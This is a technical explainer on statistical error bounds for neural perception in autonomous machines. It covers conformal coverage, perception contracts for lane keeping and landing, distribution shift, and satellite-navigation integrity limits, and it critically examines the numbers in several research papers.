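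These are the minimum numbers for the conformal guarantee. An engineer needs 998 runs to claim with 95% confidence that one particular limit has a per-run coverage of 0.997, the same number as for independent images.

Thousands of runs are easy to produce in a simulator but not on a real runway. The 38 landing approaches in the runway-detection test set would support a per-run coverage level of at most 38/39, or about 0.974.

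The level also applies only to runs of the same length as the calibration runs. A ten-minute drive consists of 30 runs of 20 seconds. Even if each resembles the calibration runs, the union bound guarantees only a 91% chance that the whole drive has no exceedance.

### Calibration in the same closed loop

Runs are exchangeable only if the machine behaves in the same way during calibration and in use. This is hard to ensure because the error bound often affects how the machine behaves.

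Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, faced this problem with a simulated robot that moves around circular obstacles. The robot has a noisy position sensor instead of a perception network, but the statistics are the same. A safety filter changes any steering command that could lead to a collision if the state estimate were off by as much as the bound allows. A larger bound makes the filter intervene earlier, which changes the robot's path, and the errors on the new path could differ from those used to calculate the bound.

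The calibration data were 500 runs of the robot with the filter switched on, each scored by its largest estimation error. At a level of 95%, the bound is the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. The guarantee explicitly assumes that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed loop, with the same controller and filter.

The scores use only the errors at the sampling times, which are 0.02 seconds apart, so Jahanshahi and Chen also bound how much an error can grow between samples. In their example, the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second, which adds only about 0.0003 to the overall bound. The added amount would be larger for a system that samples less often or whose errors grow faster.

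To deal with the circularity, they put the new bound into the filter, recorded new runs, and repeated this until the bound settled. But their example is an easy one, because the robot's steering command affects its true and estimated motion in the same way and cancels out of the error, so changing the filter doesn't change the errors. With a camera, a different path produces different images, so the bound may take many rounds to settle or may never settle.

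A planner that chooses among several paths can cause a similar problem. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) also scores each trajectory by its largest error, after scaling, and warns that the guarantee does not cover all the candidates a planner examines at once. The planner may favour a path because an error makes it look safer than it is, and the chosen path is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration paths.

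An engineer can avoid the circularity by building the filter for a fixed bound, then checking that bound on new runs of the complete system without changing the filter. If 16 or fewer of 500 independent runs have an error above the bound, the binomial calculation gives a per-run coverage of at least 95%, at 95% confidence.

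## Automated landing: bounds derived from what the controller can tolerate

An engineer can also work out how large an error the controller tolerates before looking at the network's errors. The engineer then uses the test set to measure how often the network's errors stay within that tolerance.

The toy car from the first section stays in its lane with any error bound below about 1.8 m, the distance from the centre to the lane edge, so its tolerance is about 1.8 m. The size of the three largest test errors did not affect the 0.6 m bound, but it does affect how many errors fall within the tolerance. If those three errors were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m, all 1,000 test errors would be within it, but if they were 5, 20 and 60 m, only 997 would be.

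Researchers at the University of Illinois use the term "perception contract" for a bound tied to a safety requirement in this way. In software engineering, a contract is a commitment about what a program will output for a given input, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A perception contract lists the permitted estimates for each true state. The safety argument again requires both correctness (the machine meets its requirement under every permitted estimate) and conformance (the network produces only permitted estimates). *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines the contracts by the errors that preserve an invariant, a condition that stays true once it holds.

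### The room for error in a lane

The method began with lane keeping. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, studied a simulated electric car that follows a lane 4 m wide at 2.8 m/s. LaneNet supplies the estimated offset d in metres and the estimated heading difference ψ in radians, and the controller computes

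steering angle = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / 2.8),

up to a limit of 35 degrees. Hsieh and colleagues required that the tracking error, √(d² + ψ²) for the true values, never increase from one step to the next.

With their constants, the tolerance for a car parallel to the lane shrinks as the car gets closer to the centre. At 1 m from the centre, the controller steers 9 degrees towards it if the estimates are perfect, so the network can misjudge the heading by up to 9 degrees in the harmful direction before the car steers the wrong way. At 10 cm, the tolerance is only 0.9 degrees. On the centreline it is zero, because the tracking error is already zero and any steering would increase it.

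Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into up to 160 cells by offset and heading. In each cell, a linear regression on labelled images predicts the network's typical estimate for each true value, and this prediction is the centre of the permitted set. If the network tends to place the car too far left in that cell, the set shifts left. An optimization program then finds the estimate nearest the centre that would increase the tracking error from some state in the cell. The set's radius is slightly less than the distance from the centre to that estimate.

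The proof of correctness always succeeds, because the method leaves out of the permitted set every estimate that would break it. In some cells, even the network's typical estimate would increase the tracking error, so the permitted set is empty and the proof holds trivially. A successful proof is therefore no evidence about the network. The only evidence is what Hsieh and colleagues call precision, the share of a cell's test images whose estimates fall inside the permitted set, which is the cell's empirical conditional coverage.

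They used at least 300 images per cell. By their formula, the true precision is then at least the measured precision minus 0.062, with a probability of at least 0.9. Even a perfect score on 300 images would therefore support a bound of only 0.938, whereas the binomial calculation would support 0.992. With the finest grid, precision was above 0.9 in several cells but close to zero near the middle of the lane, although a car that is centred and aligned is in no danger.

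When Hsieh and colleagues replaced the requirement with a looser one, that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the low scores in the middle disappeared. The low scores at the extremes of offset and heading, where the car is at risk, remained. The network was the same in both cases, so a low precision may mean that the network is bad, or only that the engineer set a stricter requirement than is necessary for safety.

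The shape of the permitted set also affects the score. Hsieh and colleagues used a disc, in which 1 m of offset counts the same as 1 radian of heading. For the parallel car 1 m from the centre, a disc around the true values can have a radius of at most 0.16. That disc excludes a 20 cm offset error, although the car could tolerate almost 1 m if the heading estimate were correct. The researchers note that their method also works with other shapes and scalings.

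Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe. They spread their test images evenly over the states and simulated conditions, but a real car would encounter some of these more often than others.

### A drone that measures again

A machine can also compare its error bound with its tolerance while it is running. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023), a real quadcopter landed on a pad with a printed marker. Standard vision software estimated the pad's position, and a small neural network turned each estimate into an ellipsoid meant to contain the true position. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. If the ellipsoid was too large to fit in the box, the quadcopter flew closer and measured again.

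The controller landed correctly in all 10 trials, while a version that relied on its first measurement succeeded in one. The difference is too large to be luck, but ten successes alone only support a success rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence.

On test flights, 0.19% of the ellipsoids did not contain the true position. Sun and colleagues describe about 300 measurements per test, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so this test must have included more. The rate covers all ellipsoids, but the drone lands only when the ellipsoid is small enough. If 5% of the ellipsoids were small enough and all the misses were among them, the miss rate at landing would be 3.8%. Most of the error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag by enlarging the camera's buffer, the miss rate rose in steps to 11.05%.

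### A landing aircraft and a quantity that must fall

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies contracts to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at an angle of 3 degrees and a speed of 10 m/s. A network finds known points on the runway in the front camera's image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. Onboard sensors measure its orientation directly.

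The requirement uses a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path. If V always falls while the aircraft is outside a target region, the aircraft must eventually reach that region. Suppose an aircraft is p metres to one side of the path, and its controller moves it back at a speed of k times the estimated offset, where k is positive. With an error e in the estimate, the rate of change of p is −k(p + e). For V = p²/2, this gives

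rate of change of V = −k p (p + e).

V falls as long as the error does not reverse the sign of the estimate, so the aircraft tolerates an error of almost 20 m when it is 20 m from the path, and almost 3.6 m when it is 3.6 m away. The tolerance again shrinks to zero on the path, but V has to fall only outside the target region. This avoids the problem that produced low scores in the middle of the lane.

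For the full aircraft, Li and colleagues use

V = ½ (x² + y² + z²) + 5 [(1 − cos φ) + (1 − cos θ) + (1 − cos ψ)],

where x, y and z are the deviations from the planned position in metres, and φ, θ and ψ are the deviations in roll, pitch and yaw. The target region contains all states with V at most 6.48, which is half of 3.6², so the aircraft is within 3.6 m of its planned position there. The region hardly limits orientation. An aircraft exactly on the path would still be inside it with a roll error of 100 degrees.

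Outside the region, V has to fall by at least 0.001 per second. The approach takes about 230 seconds, so this condition guarantees a fall of only 0.23. An aircraft that starts 10 m off the path with the right orientation has a V of 50, and the guarantee alone would bring it about 2 cm closer to the path by touchdown. The controller probably does far better, but proving a faster fall would require tighter limits on perception errors. The condition is more useful for an aircraft that starts inside the target region. V has to fall as soon as it exceeds 6.48, so the aircraft cannot leave the region while the network conforms.

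### Checking the contract and shrinking the conditions

Hsieh and colleagues derive the size of each permitted set from the requirement. Li and colleagues derive the size from data and then change the permitted conditions until the requirement holds, so their method lies between the two directions.

Their algorithm first samples states and environments and runs the perception system on them. A regression gives the centre of the permitted set at each state. A second regression gives a radius that varies with the state and contains a chosen share of the sampled estimates. To claim a true conformance of at least c with probability 1 − δ, Li and colleagues set that share to c + ε and use

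n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. With 99% confidence, a conformance of 0.9 and a gap ε of 0.01 require about 23,000 samples. A conformance of 0.997 leaves room for a gap of at most 0.003, and a gap of 0.002 requires about 576,000.

The formula does not account for the algorithm fitting the permitted sets to the same samples, but the effect is probably small for a simple regression on tens of thousands of samples.

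Next, the algorithm checks whether V falls for every permitted estimate. It divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a formula or network. CROWN encloses each curved function, such as a sine, between two straight-line functions that are valid across the cell. It carries these through the calculation to get an upper limit on the rate of change of V. If the limit is negative in every cell outside the target region, V falls throughout those cells. The limit can be positive even where V falls, because the straight-line bounds are loose. Smaller cells tighten the bounds, but halving the cell width in all six dimensions produces 64 times as many cells.

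If the check fails, the algorithm removes some of the permitted environments, learns a new contract for the rest and checks again. It keeps a nominal environment in which the perception system should work well, and the permitted set shrinks towards it. The algorithm outputs a contract and an operating design domain, the range of conditions in which the contract applies.

Li and colleagues ran the algorithm on two sets of images. The first set was rendered, and varied in ambient light, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.2, and in the angle of the sun. The second consisted of Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light from 0.6 to 1 and snow from 0 to 0.4. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which the aircraft meets the stability condition.

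These ranges were not convex, so a condition between two permitted ones may be forbidden. A rule such as "land only when the light is above 0.6" might therefore permit unsafe conditions or exclude safe ones. To use the result, an aircraft would have to measure the light and the sun's angle and look them up on a map. The map would not account for factors that nobody varied, such as worn runway paint.

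Narrower conditions make the proof possible, but the network's estimates must still fall within the permitted sets. Li and colleagues define a contract as containing the estimate at every state in every permitted environment, and their stability theorem relies on this. Their learning step ensures it for only a chosen share of the estimates, although another theorem describes the algorithm's output as a valid contract. At ten estimates per second, an approach involves about 2,300 estimates. With a conformance of 0.99, an average of 23 would fall outside the permitted sets, and V may rise each time.

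### Cruise control with 91.2% conformance

Miao and colleagues tested what happens when conformance is well below 100%. Their correction module for the car with LaneNet and Yolo takes each estimate and finds a set of true states that could have produced it. It then passes the riskiest state in the set to the controller, such as the one in which the car is closest to the vehicle ahead.

A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, generates the set. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in the driving simulator CARLA, and trained the network on 80% of them. On test data from scenarios outside the training set, the network's sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem that the corrected car stays safe assumes that the sets always contain the true state.

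The theorem also assumes that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes in time for a vehicle 10 m ahead would also brake in time for one 20 m ahead. The assumption can fail for steering. If the set includes states near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge could take the car over the other.

The experiment covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect estimates, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%) and caused no failures in the original nine. It increased the time to finish the 33 recovered scenarios by an average of 2.8%.

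The 91.2% refers to single estimates and the 73% to whole scenarios. If misses were independent, only about 1% of runs would get through 50 estimates without a miss. Unless the misses were heavily concentrated in a few runs, many of the 33 recovered runs must have contained misses. The theorem does not apply to those runs, so the evidence that they were safe comes from the simulation.

Miao and colleagues found non-conforming estimates in the logs of the 12 remaining failures and attributed the failures to them. But at a miss rate of 8.8%, almost any log would probably contain some. They do not report comparing these logs with those of the recovered runs, which they would need to do to show that the misses caused the failures.

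Their results for each controller suggest that how much error the controller could tolerate also mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with a controller based on the pure-pursuit method, which steers towards a point further along the path, and three with a version of the controller that Hsieh and colleagues used. With a simpler steering rule, the correction worked in all 15 scenarios, in the same weather and on the same roads.

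An improvement from 0 to 33 safe scenarios out of 45 is strong evidence that the correction helps in conditions like these. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose five kinds of bad weather in which the networks failed, so the result does not measure the success rate in ordinary driving.

### Starting from the errors or from the tolerance

While a team is still improving its network, it is usually better to start from the errors the controller can tolerate. These depend on the controller, the machine's motion and the requirement, so they stay the same when the network changes. Each new version needs only a test run, and a map of precision by cell shows where the team should collect more training images. The sets of Hsieh and colleagues are an exception because they are centred on the network's typical estimates. They must be recomputed for each version, which takes less than 25 minutes for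 160 cells. The binomial calculation also applies directly to permitted sets fixed before a fresh test.

If the network is finished and the controller is still changing, a bound taken from the errors is more convenient, provided that it still holds under each new controller. Lin and colleagues needed only one box to compare many combinations of gains for the taxiing aircraft. If they had started from the tolerance, they would have had to repeat the calculation and recount the test errors for each combination.

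When both are fixed, the tolerance gives the more informative number. For a given invariant, the full set of tolerated errors contains every box that passes the proof, so its coverage is at least as high as any such box's. This advantage can disappear if the engineer simplifies the set to a disc or another simple shape.

The starting point of the analysis also affects how good the same result sounds. When the bounds are derived from the network's errors at a coverage of 0.997, the taxiing aircraft fails verification. An engineer who started from the controller's tolerance could report that the controller is proved safe and that the network's conformance is about 0.9968.

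## Robots in conditions the test set did not contain

The coverage figures so far apply to new errors drawn in the same way as the test errors. If nobody has tested a network in fog, its coverage on clear days puts no limit on its errors in fog. A difference between the test conditions and the conditions in use is called a distribution shift.

Suppose a bound has a coverage of 0.997 in the tested conditions and 0.90 in fog, and 10% of the images in use show fog. The overall coverage is then

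0.9 × 0.997 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.9873.

The share of estimates whose error exceeds the bound more than quadruples, from 0.3% to 1.27%, and nearly four fifths of the exceedances occur in fog. These exceedances are also concentrated in the same runs. At ten estimates per second, a 20-second run in fog has 20 exceedances on average, compared with 0.6 in clear weather.

The coverage of 0.90 in fog is an assumption that the engineer cannot check without fog images. Coverage in fog could be zero, so the only certain lower limit on overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.997, or about 0.897, where 0.9 is the fraction of images without fog. The engineer needs to know how often fog occurs to calculate even this limit.

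Fog, nightfall on a runway and a move to a new site all change the environment. The operating conditions in a landing contract are meant to exclude such changes. But the network's errors can also change in an unchanged environment, because the controller steers the machine into states that were rare in the test set.

### Errors that depend on the controller

Retuning a controller after measuring the errors can cause this kind of shift, as new gains could for the taxiing aircraft. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a safety filter and its error bound depend on each other, though the errors there are in a model of the machine's motion, not in perception.

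A machine starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. The engineer models its velocity as equal to the command u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the model's error has size (2 + x)|u|. Under a constant command of −0.3, the machine moves right and stays safe. In 90% of the calibration runs, the error never exceeds 1.34.

The engineer builds this bound into a safety filter, which requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. According to the model, the machine then stays above 0 even if its velocity is off by 1.34. In reality, positive commands drive it left, and every run becomes unsafe within its first third. The error exceeds 1.34 in every run, so the per-run coverage falls from 0.90 to zero. A larger bound would not help, because the error when the machine reaches 0 is always twice the bound.

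Few real models have the direction of motion backwards, but milder versions of this loop are easy to imagine. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the bound in rounds, as Jahanshahi and Chen did, but they allow for the effect of each change in advance. Let r be the bound in the current filter and q the bound measured on new runs with that filter. If changing the filter's bound by 1 changes the largest error in any run by at most κ, the next bound r′ is valid when

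r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With r = 0.5, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, the next bound is 0.625, which includes 0.025 for errors that the new filter might cause. The guarantee holds in each round, and if κ is below 1/3, the bound settles close to a fixed value. κ is at least 2 in the example with the reversed motion.

Finding κ is difficult. It is derived from limits on how fast the motion, the model and the controller can change, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. With a camera, the engineer would also have to know how fast the network's error changes with position, and the side strip on the runway made that rate hard to bound.

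*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) instead assumes that calibration runs and future runs come from the same closed loop. The robot follows a leader that it must keep in its camera's view, and its perception errors have a heavier tail when the leader is near the edge of the view. A filter that keeps the leader away from the edge therefore changes how often large errors occur.

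### One score for a whole room

A bound can also be made independent of the controller, as *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does for a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network, 3DETR, draws a box around each chair it detects with a depth camera. The robot then enlarges every box on each side by the error bound, so that the box contains the whole chair.

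Dixit and colleagues calibrated this distance on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. They ran the network from 2,000 fixed robot states in each room. The room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain every visible chair from all 2,000 states. The error therefore cannot exceed the score on any route a planner chooses among these states.

The rooms are then ranked by score, as runs were in the mountain-car study. The target was for the boxes to be large enough in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence. The Beta formula gives about the 357th of the 400 scores for this target, whereas the ordinary conformal rule would use the 341st. The boxes therefore had to be enlarged by 0.75 m. When Dixit and colleagues averaged over rooms and states instead of taking the worst state, they got an enlargement of only 0.05 m.

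An extra 0.75 m around every chair would block much of the room, so the robot combines its views. It treats a spot as occupied only if every image so far has placed it inside a box. If every enlarged box contains the chair, so does their overlap, which shrinks as the robot moves. The guarantee has to cover all states at once because a single box that misses part of a chair would remove that part from the map for good.

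In simulation, Dixit and colleagues compared the two bounds in 100 new rooms. They also retuned the planner by giving ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. A room counts as a misdetection if the robot ever classified part of a chair as free space.

| Error bound | Weight on remaining distance | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over states | 1 | 54% | 14% |
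| Average over states | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst state | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The large difference between the two bounds is convincing, but the effect of retuning is less clear. With the average-based bound, misdetections rose by ten rooms in 100, which could partly be chance, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. A shift can therefore make errors exceed the bound more often without making the robot less safe.

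Fine-tuning the network on some of the rooms can reduce the enlargement, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the enlargement was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 rooms for tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of tests. With 100 calibration rooms, the bound has to be about the 94th smallest of the 100 scores to give the same confidence, so it depends on the few worst rooms.

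The real robot was safe in 27 of 30 rooms, but with the average-based bound it hit a chair in half of them. These 27 successes alone support a safety rate of at least 76% at 95% confidence, which is consistent with the 85% target but does not establish it. The real rooms also had four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones. Strictly, the guarantee did not cover the real rooms, so the result is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates a modest change in conditions.

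The guarantee covers new rooms only if they come from the same source as the calibration rooms. It also assumes that the chairs stay still and the robot knows its own position. The 2,000 states are a sample, so an image taken between two of them is covered only if the network's boxes there are no worse than at the sampled states.

For the taxiing aircraft, an environment would be one runway in one kind of light. The map that Chakraborty and Bansal built from a million images would supply only one score. Coverage of 0.997 requires at least 333 scores, and computing them at 6.5 hours each would take about 90 days.

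### Ranges of probabilities instead of a box

When the new conditions come from a different source, an engineer can collect some data from that source and check whether the old error model still fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines such a check with a proof of safety.

The method first divides the states into small tiles and the perception errors into bins. For each tile, it counts how often the error falls in each bin and computes a confidence interval for the true probability. For example, if 20 of 100 images in a tile have an error between 0.1 and 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.29. The method widens these confidence intervals somewhat to account for the number of bins in a tile.

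The result is an interval Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov chain, a system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Here, each error probability is known only to within a range, and a tile may lead to several next tiles because it contains many exact states. A program called a model checker computes the lowest probability that a run is safe, written 1 − β, over all possible combinations of error probabilities and next tiles.

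The model checker can use a large error only as often as the ranges allow, unlike the opponent in reachability analysis. The proof therefore gives a probability of safety directly, even for a controller that could fail after a long enough run of bad errors.

The model has to specify how errors follow one another, and it does so by drawing a new error at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current tile. The model can therefore represent a misleading strip at a fixed place, but not dirt on the lens that affects one whole run. If errors persist like that, the true probability of failure could be much higher than the model implies.

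Tail errors are also easy to miss. As published, the algorithm computes ranges only for error intervals that occurred at least once in a tile, and an error with a probability of 0.003 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 100 images. The adjustment for multiple intervals applies within each tile, not across all tiles, so the stated confidence for the whole model is probably too high.

### Checking the model in a new environment

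To check the fit, Peper and colleagues collect runs in the new environment and count the errors in each tile again. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all distributions of errors over the intervals as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. They draw many distributions from the updated belief. The share of these inside the old ranges is the probability that the old model still describes the tile. They write the overall fit as 1 − γ.

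Together, the two numbers mean that, with probability 1 − γ, the chance of a safe run in the new environment is guaranteed to be at least 1 − β. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a lower limit on the overall probability of a safe run, which is 0.72 if the fit is 0.8 and the guaranteed safety is 0.9. A poor fit lowers this limit towards zero but does not show that the machine is unsafe.

The theorem requires the model to fit in all tiles at once, but the experiments report the median fit across tiles, because tiles with few new images would otherwise dominate the result. The median is risky when errors change only in certain places. If a misleading strip in a new environment affected a tenth of the tiles, the median would hardly change.

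The first experiment simulates an agent that walks towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with noise. The agent succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the furthest start and 0.84 from the nearest. The model is conservative, since the agent itself used only about a fifth of the transitions the model allows.

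Peper and colleagues tested new environments by simulating 1,000 runs in each of 14 cases. The guaranteed probability of success in this test was 0.58.

| Environment | Cases | Actual success rate | Median fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3 units | 10 | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but these shifts were large enough to make the agent aim outside the target zone. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the check, because they could not label them conclusively as inside or outside the model. In the unchanged environment, multiplying the fit by the guaranteed safety gives only 0.38 to 0.45, although the agent succeeded every time.

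Narrow ranges make it easier to prove safety but harder for new data to fit, and smaller tiles have a similar effect. When Peper and colleagues reduced the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5, the guaranteed safety rose from 0.036 to 0.9998 and the fit fell from 0.46 to 0.41. (The 0.9998 is far above the 0.69 to 0.84 for tiles of the same size, presumably because the start or the noise was different.)

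The second experiment uses the mountain car, with random noise added to its camera images. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and the car had to reach the top within 200 steps. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.9991 from two starts, but both had the car close to the top and moving fast. Its equations of motion show that it would get there within five steps even with the engine in full reverse, so the result is almost no evidence about the perception network.

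Peper and colleagues then checked the model against 50 new runs with the same image noise. They did not report a check with stronger noise, although in their sample images of a car at one position, the error rose from 0.25 at the tested noise level to 0.58 at five times that level, on a track 1.8 units long. The evidence that the method detects a changed environment therefore comes only from the waypoint experiment, which has no camera.

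The method also needs a lot of data. The mountain car has two state variables, each divided into about 30 parts. Dividing the landing aircraft's six variables the same way would produce more than 700 million tiles, each needing its own images. Peper and colleagues suggest tiles of varying size and smooth statistical models as possible remedies.

An engineer can take the worst case over visual conditions instead of estimating their probabilities. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned image generator, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. The paper assumes that every real image is within a fixed distance of one the generator can produce. That assumption is most doubtful in conditions missing from the generator's training images.

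### Reweighting and widening the bound

If the engineer knows how conditions will change, the old test errors remain useful. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and others introduced in 2019, counts each error in proportion to

(how common its conditions are in use) / (how common they were in the test set).

In the first section's example, 40 of the 1,000 test images showed dusk, and all three exceedances occurred in those 40. If half of a commuter's images show dusk, each dusk error counts 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 times and each daylight error about 0.52 times. The three exceedances then have a total weight of 37.5 out of 1,000, so the bound of 0.6 m has an estimated coverage of only 0.9625 for this commuter.

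The test set is too small to give a better bound at 0.997 coverage. The conformal rule includes the new image in the total weight, and a new dusk image contributes 12.5 of 1,012.5, or 1.2%. This exceeds the permitted 0.3%, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound would require at least 167 dusk images in the test set.

Reweighting requires that only the frequency of conditions changes, while the errors under each condition stay the same. It cannot help with snow if the test set contains none, because the ratio of snow's new frequency to its frequency in the test set would have zero in the denominator. Dusk and daylight are easy to count, but for whole images the engineer would need the relative probability of each image before and after the change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are difficult to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and that this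 has held back practical use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that estimating the ratios can reduce the coverage.

If the ratios are unknown, an engineer may still be able to put an upper limit on the size of the shift. Robust conformal prediction widens the bound to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the test distribution. The result depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance. One measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.1, coverage can fall by at most 0.1. But to keep a coverage of 0.997, the distance has to be below 0.003, so an entirely unknown condition must appear in fewer than 0.3% of images. If the engineer instead knows that fog enlarges each error by at most 0.2 m, adding 0.2 m to the bound is enough, however often fog occurs.

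Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) state in *When Environments Shift* that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They studied a simulated car that predicts the paths of other road users, so its errors are prediction errors rather than perception errors. The car measures a quantity linked to the change, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces typical errors for the measured value. They then widen the error bound to allow for the model's inaccuracy, which they estimate from a few runs in the new conditions or in the most similar known ones.

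The tests used ten simulated environments, five of which had supplied the generator's training data. The widened bounds met the 90% coverage target in all ten. With a bound calibrated in a single environment, the car often collided when it planned its whole route at the start. It collided less often when it replanned at every step, even where coverage had dropped, because it could correct its route as it saw where other agents went.

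The method can respond only to changes that affect the measured quantity. A car that measures traffic density would keep the same bound when fog comes down on an empty road.

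## Satellite navigation: bounding errors of one in ten million

A coverage of 0.997 leaves three errors in 1,000 outside the bound. When satellite navigation guides an aircraft to a runway, only about one error in ten million may fall outside the bound, a rate 30,000 times lower. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers have recently applied their methods to neural networks that find a runway in camera images.

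### The risk permitted in one approach

A satellite receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates its position from those distances. An aviation receiver also calculates a protection level, a limit that the position error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. The protection level changes as the satellites move across the sky. Each operation also has a fixed alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate, similar to the tolerance behind a landing contract. While the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew may rely on the position. Otherwise the system counts as unavailable, and the aircraft must navigate by other means.

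Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds its limit and no timely warning reaches the crew. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the permitted values in a standard called Annex 10, which member states copy into national rules. Sierra Leone's version, SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), includes these requirements:

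| Operation | Permitted integrity risk | Time-to-alert | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight near an airport | 1 in 10 million per hour | 15 s | 1.85 km | none |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 1 in 10 million per hour | 10 s | 556 m | none |
| Approach with basic vertical guidance (APV-I) | 2 in 10 million per approach | 10 s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Category I precision approach | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 s | 40 m | 10 to 35 m |

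According to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a summary by Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF, Amendment 95 changes the definitions of area navigation and related terms from 26 November 2026 but leaves these limits unchanged. An expert panel of the US regulator, the FAA, split the approach risk evenly between horizontal and vertical errors, which leaves 1 in 10 million for each.

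The probability applies to a whole approach, which lasts about 150 seconds. At ten estimates per second, a perception network with a coverage of 0.997 would exceed its error bounds an average of 4.5 times per approach.

ICAO's *Revised SBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* requires a satellite augmentation system, which broadcasts corrections and warnings to aircraft, to meet the integrity requirement anytime and anywhere in its service area. Meeting it on average over many places is not enough either. This requires conditional coverage, which no distribution-free method can usefully provide at every point, so satellite engineers have to make assumptions about the errors.

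### From ranging errors to a protection level

The standard method is overbounding, which replaces the unknown distribution of real errors with a normal distribution that has tails at least as heavy. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* traces it to a paper by Bruce DeCleene in 2000. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system, of which GPS is one.)

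The engineer starts with the error in the measured distance to one satellite and looks for a standard deviation σ large enough that, for every positive x,

P(error > x) ≤ P(normal error > x),

with the same condition for errors below −x. (The column states the inequalities the other way round, which would give the normal distribution lighter tails than the real errors.) A larger σ makes the condition easier to meet but increases the protection level.

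Next, the receiver combines the satellites. Its vertical error is approximately a weighted sum of the ranging errors, s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …, where the weights depend on the positions of the satellites. If the ranging errors are independent, the bound for the vertical error has the variance

σ_v² = s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + …

DeCleene showed that the combined normal distribution still bounds the combined error if the real errors and their bounds have symmetric, single-peaked distributions centred on zero.

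The protection level is then σ_v times a fixed factor, as *SBAS Protection Levels with Gauss-Markov K-Factors for Any Integrity Target* (Antic, Maliet and Trilles, 2023) describes. For vertical errors in a precision approach, the factor is 5.33, because a normally distributed error is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero about once in ten million draws. If σ_v is 3 m, the protection level is 16 m. The aircraft may then use the position if the vertical alert limit is 35 m, but not if it is 10 m.

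The factor of 5.33 is based on a single error that stays the same throughout the approach. If the error were instead drawn independently every second for 150 seconds, the factor would have to be about 6.2 to keep the same risk per approach. Under a normal distribution, this increases the protection level by only 16%.

### Two tails with the same bound at 0.997

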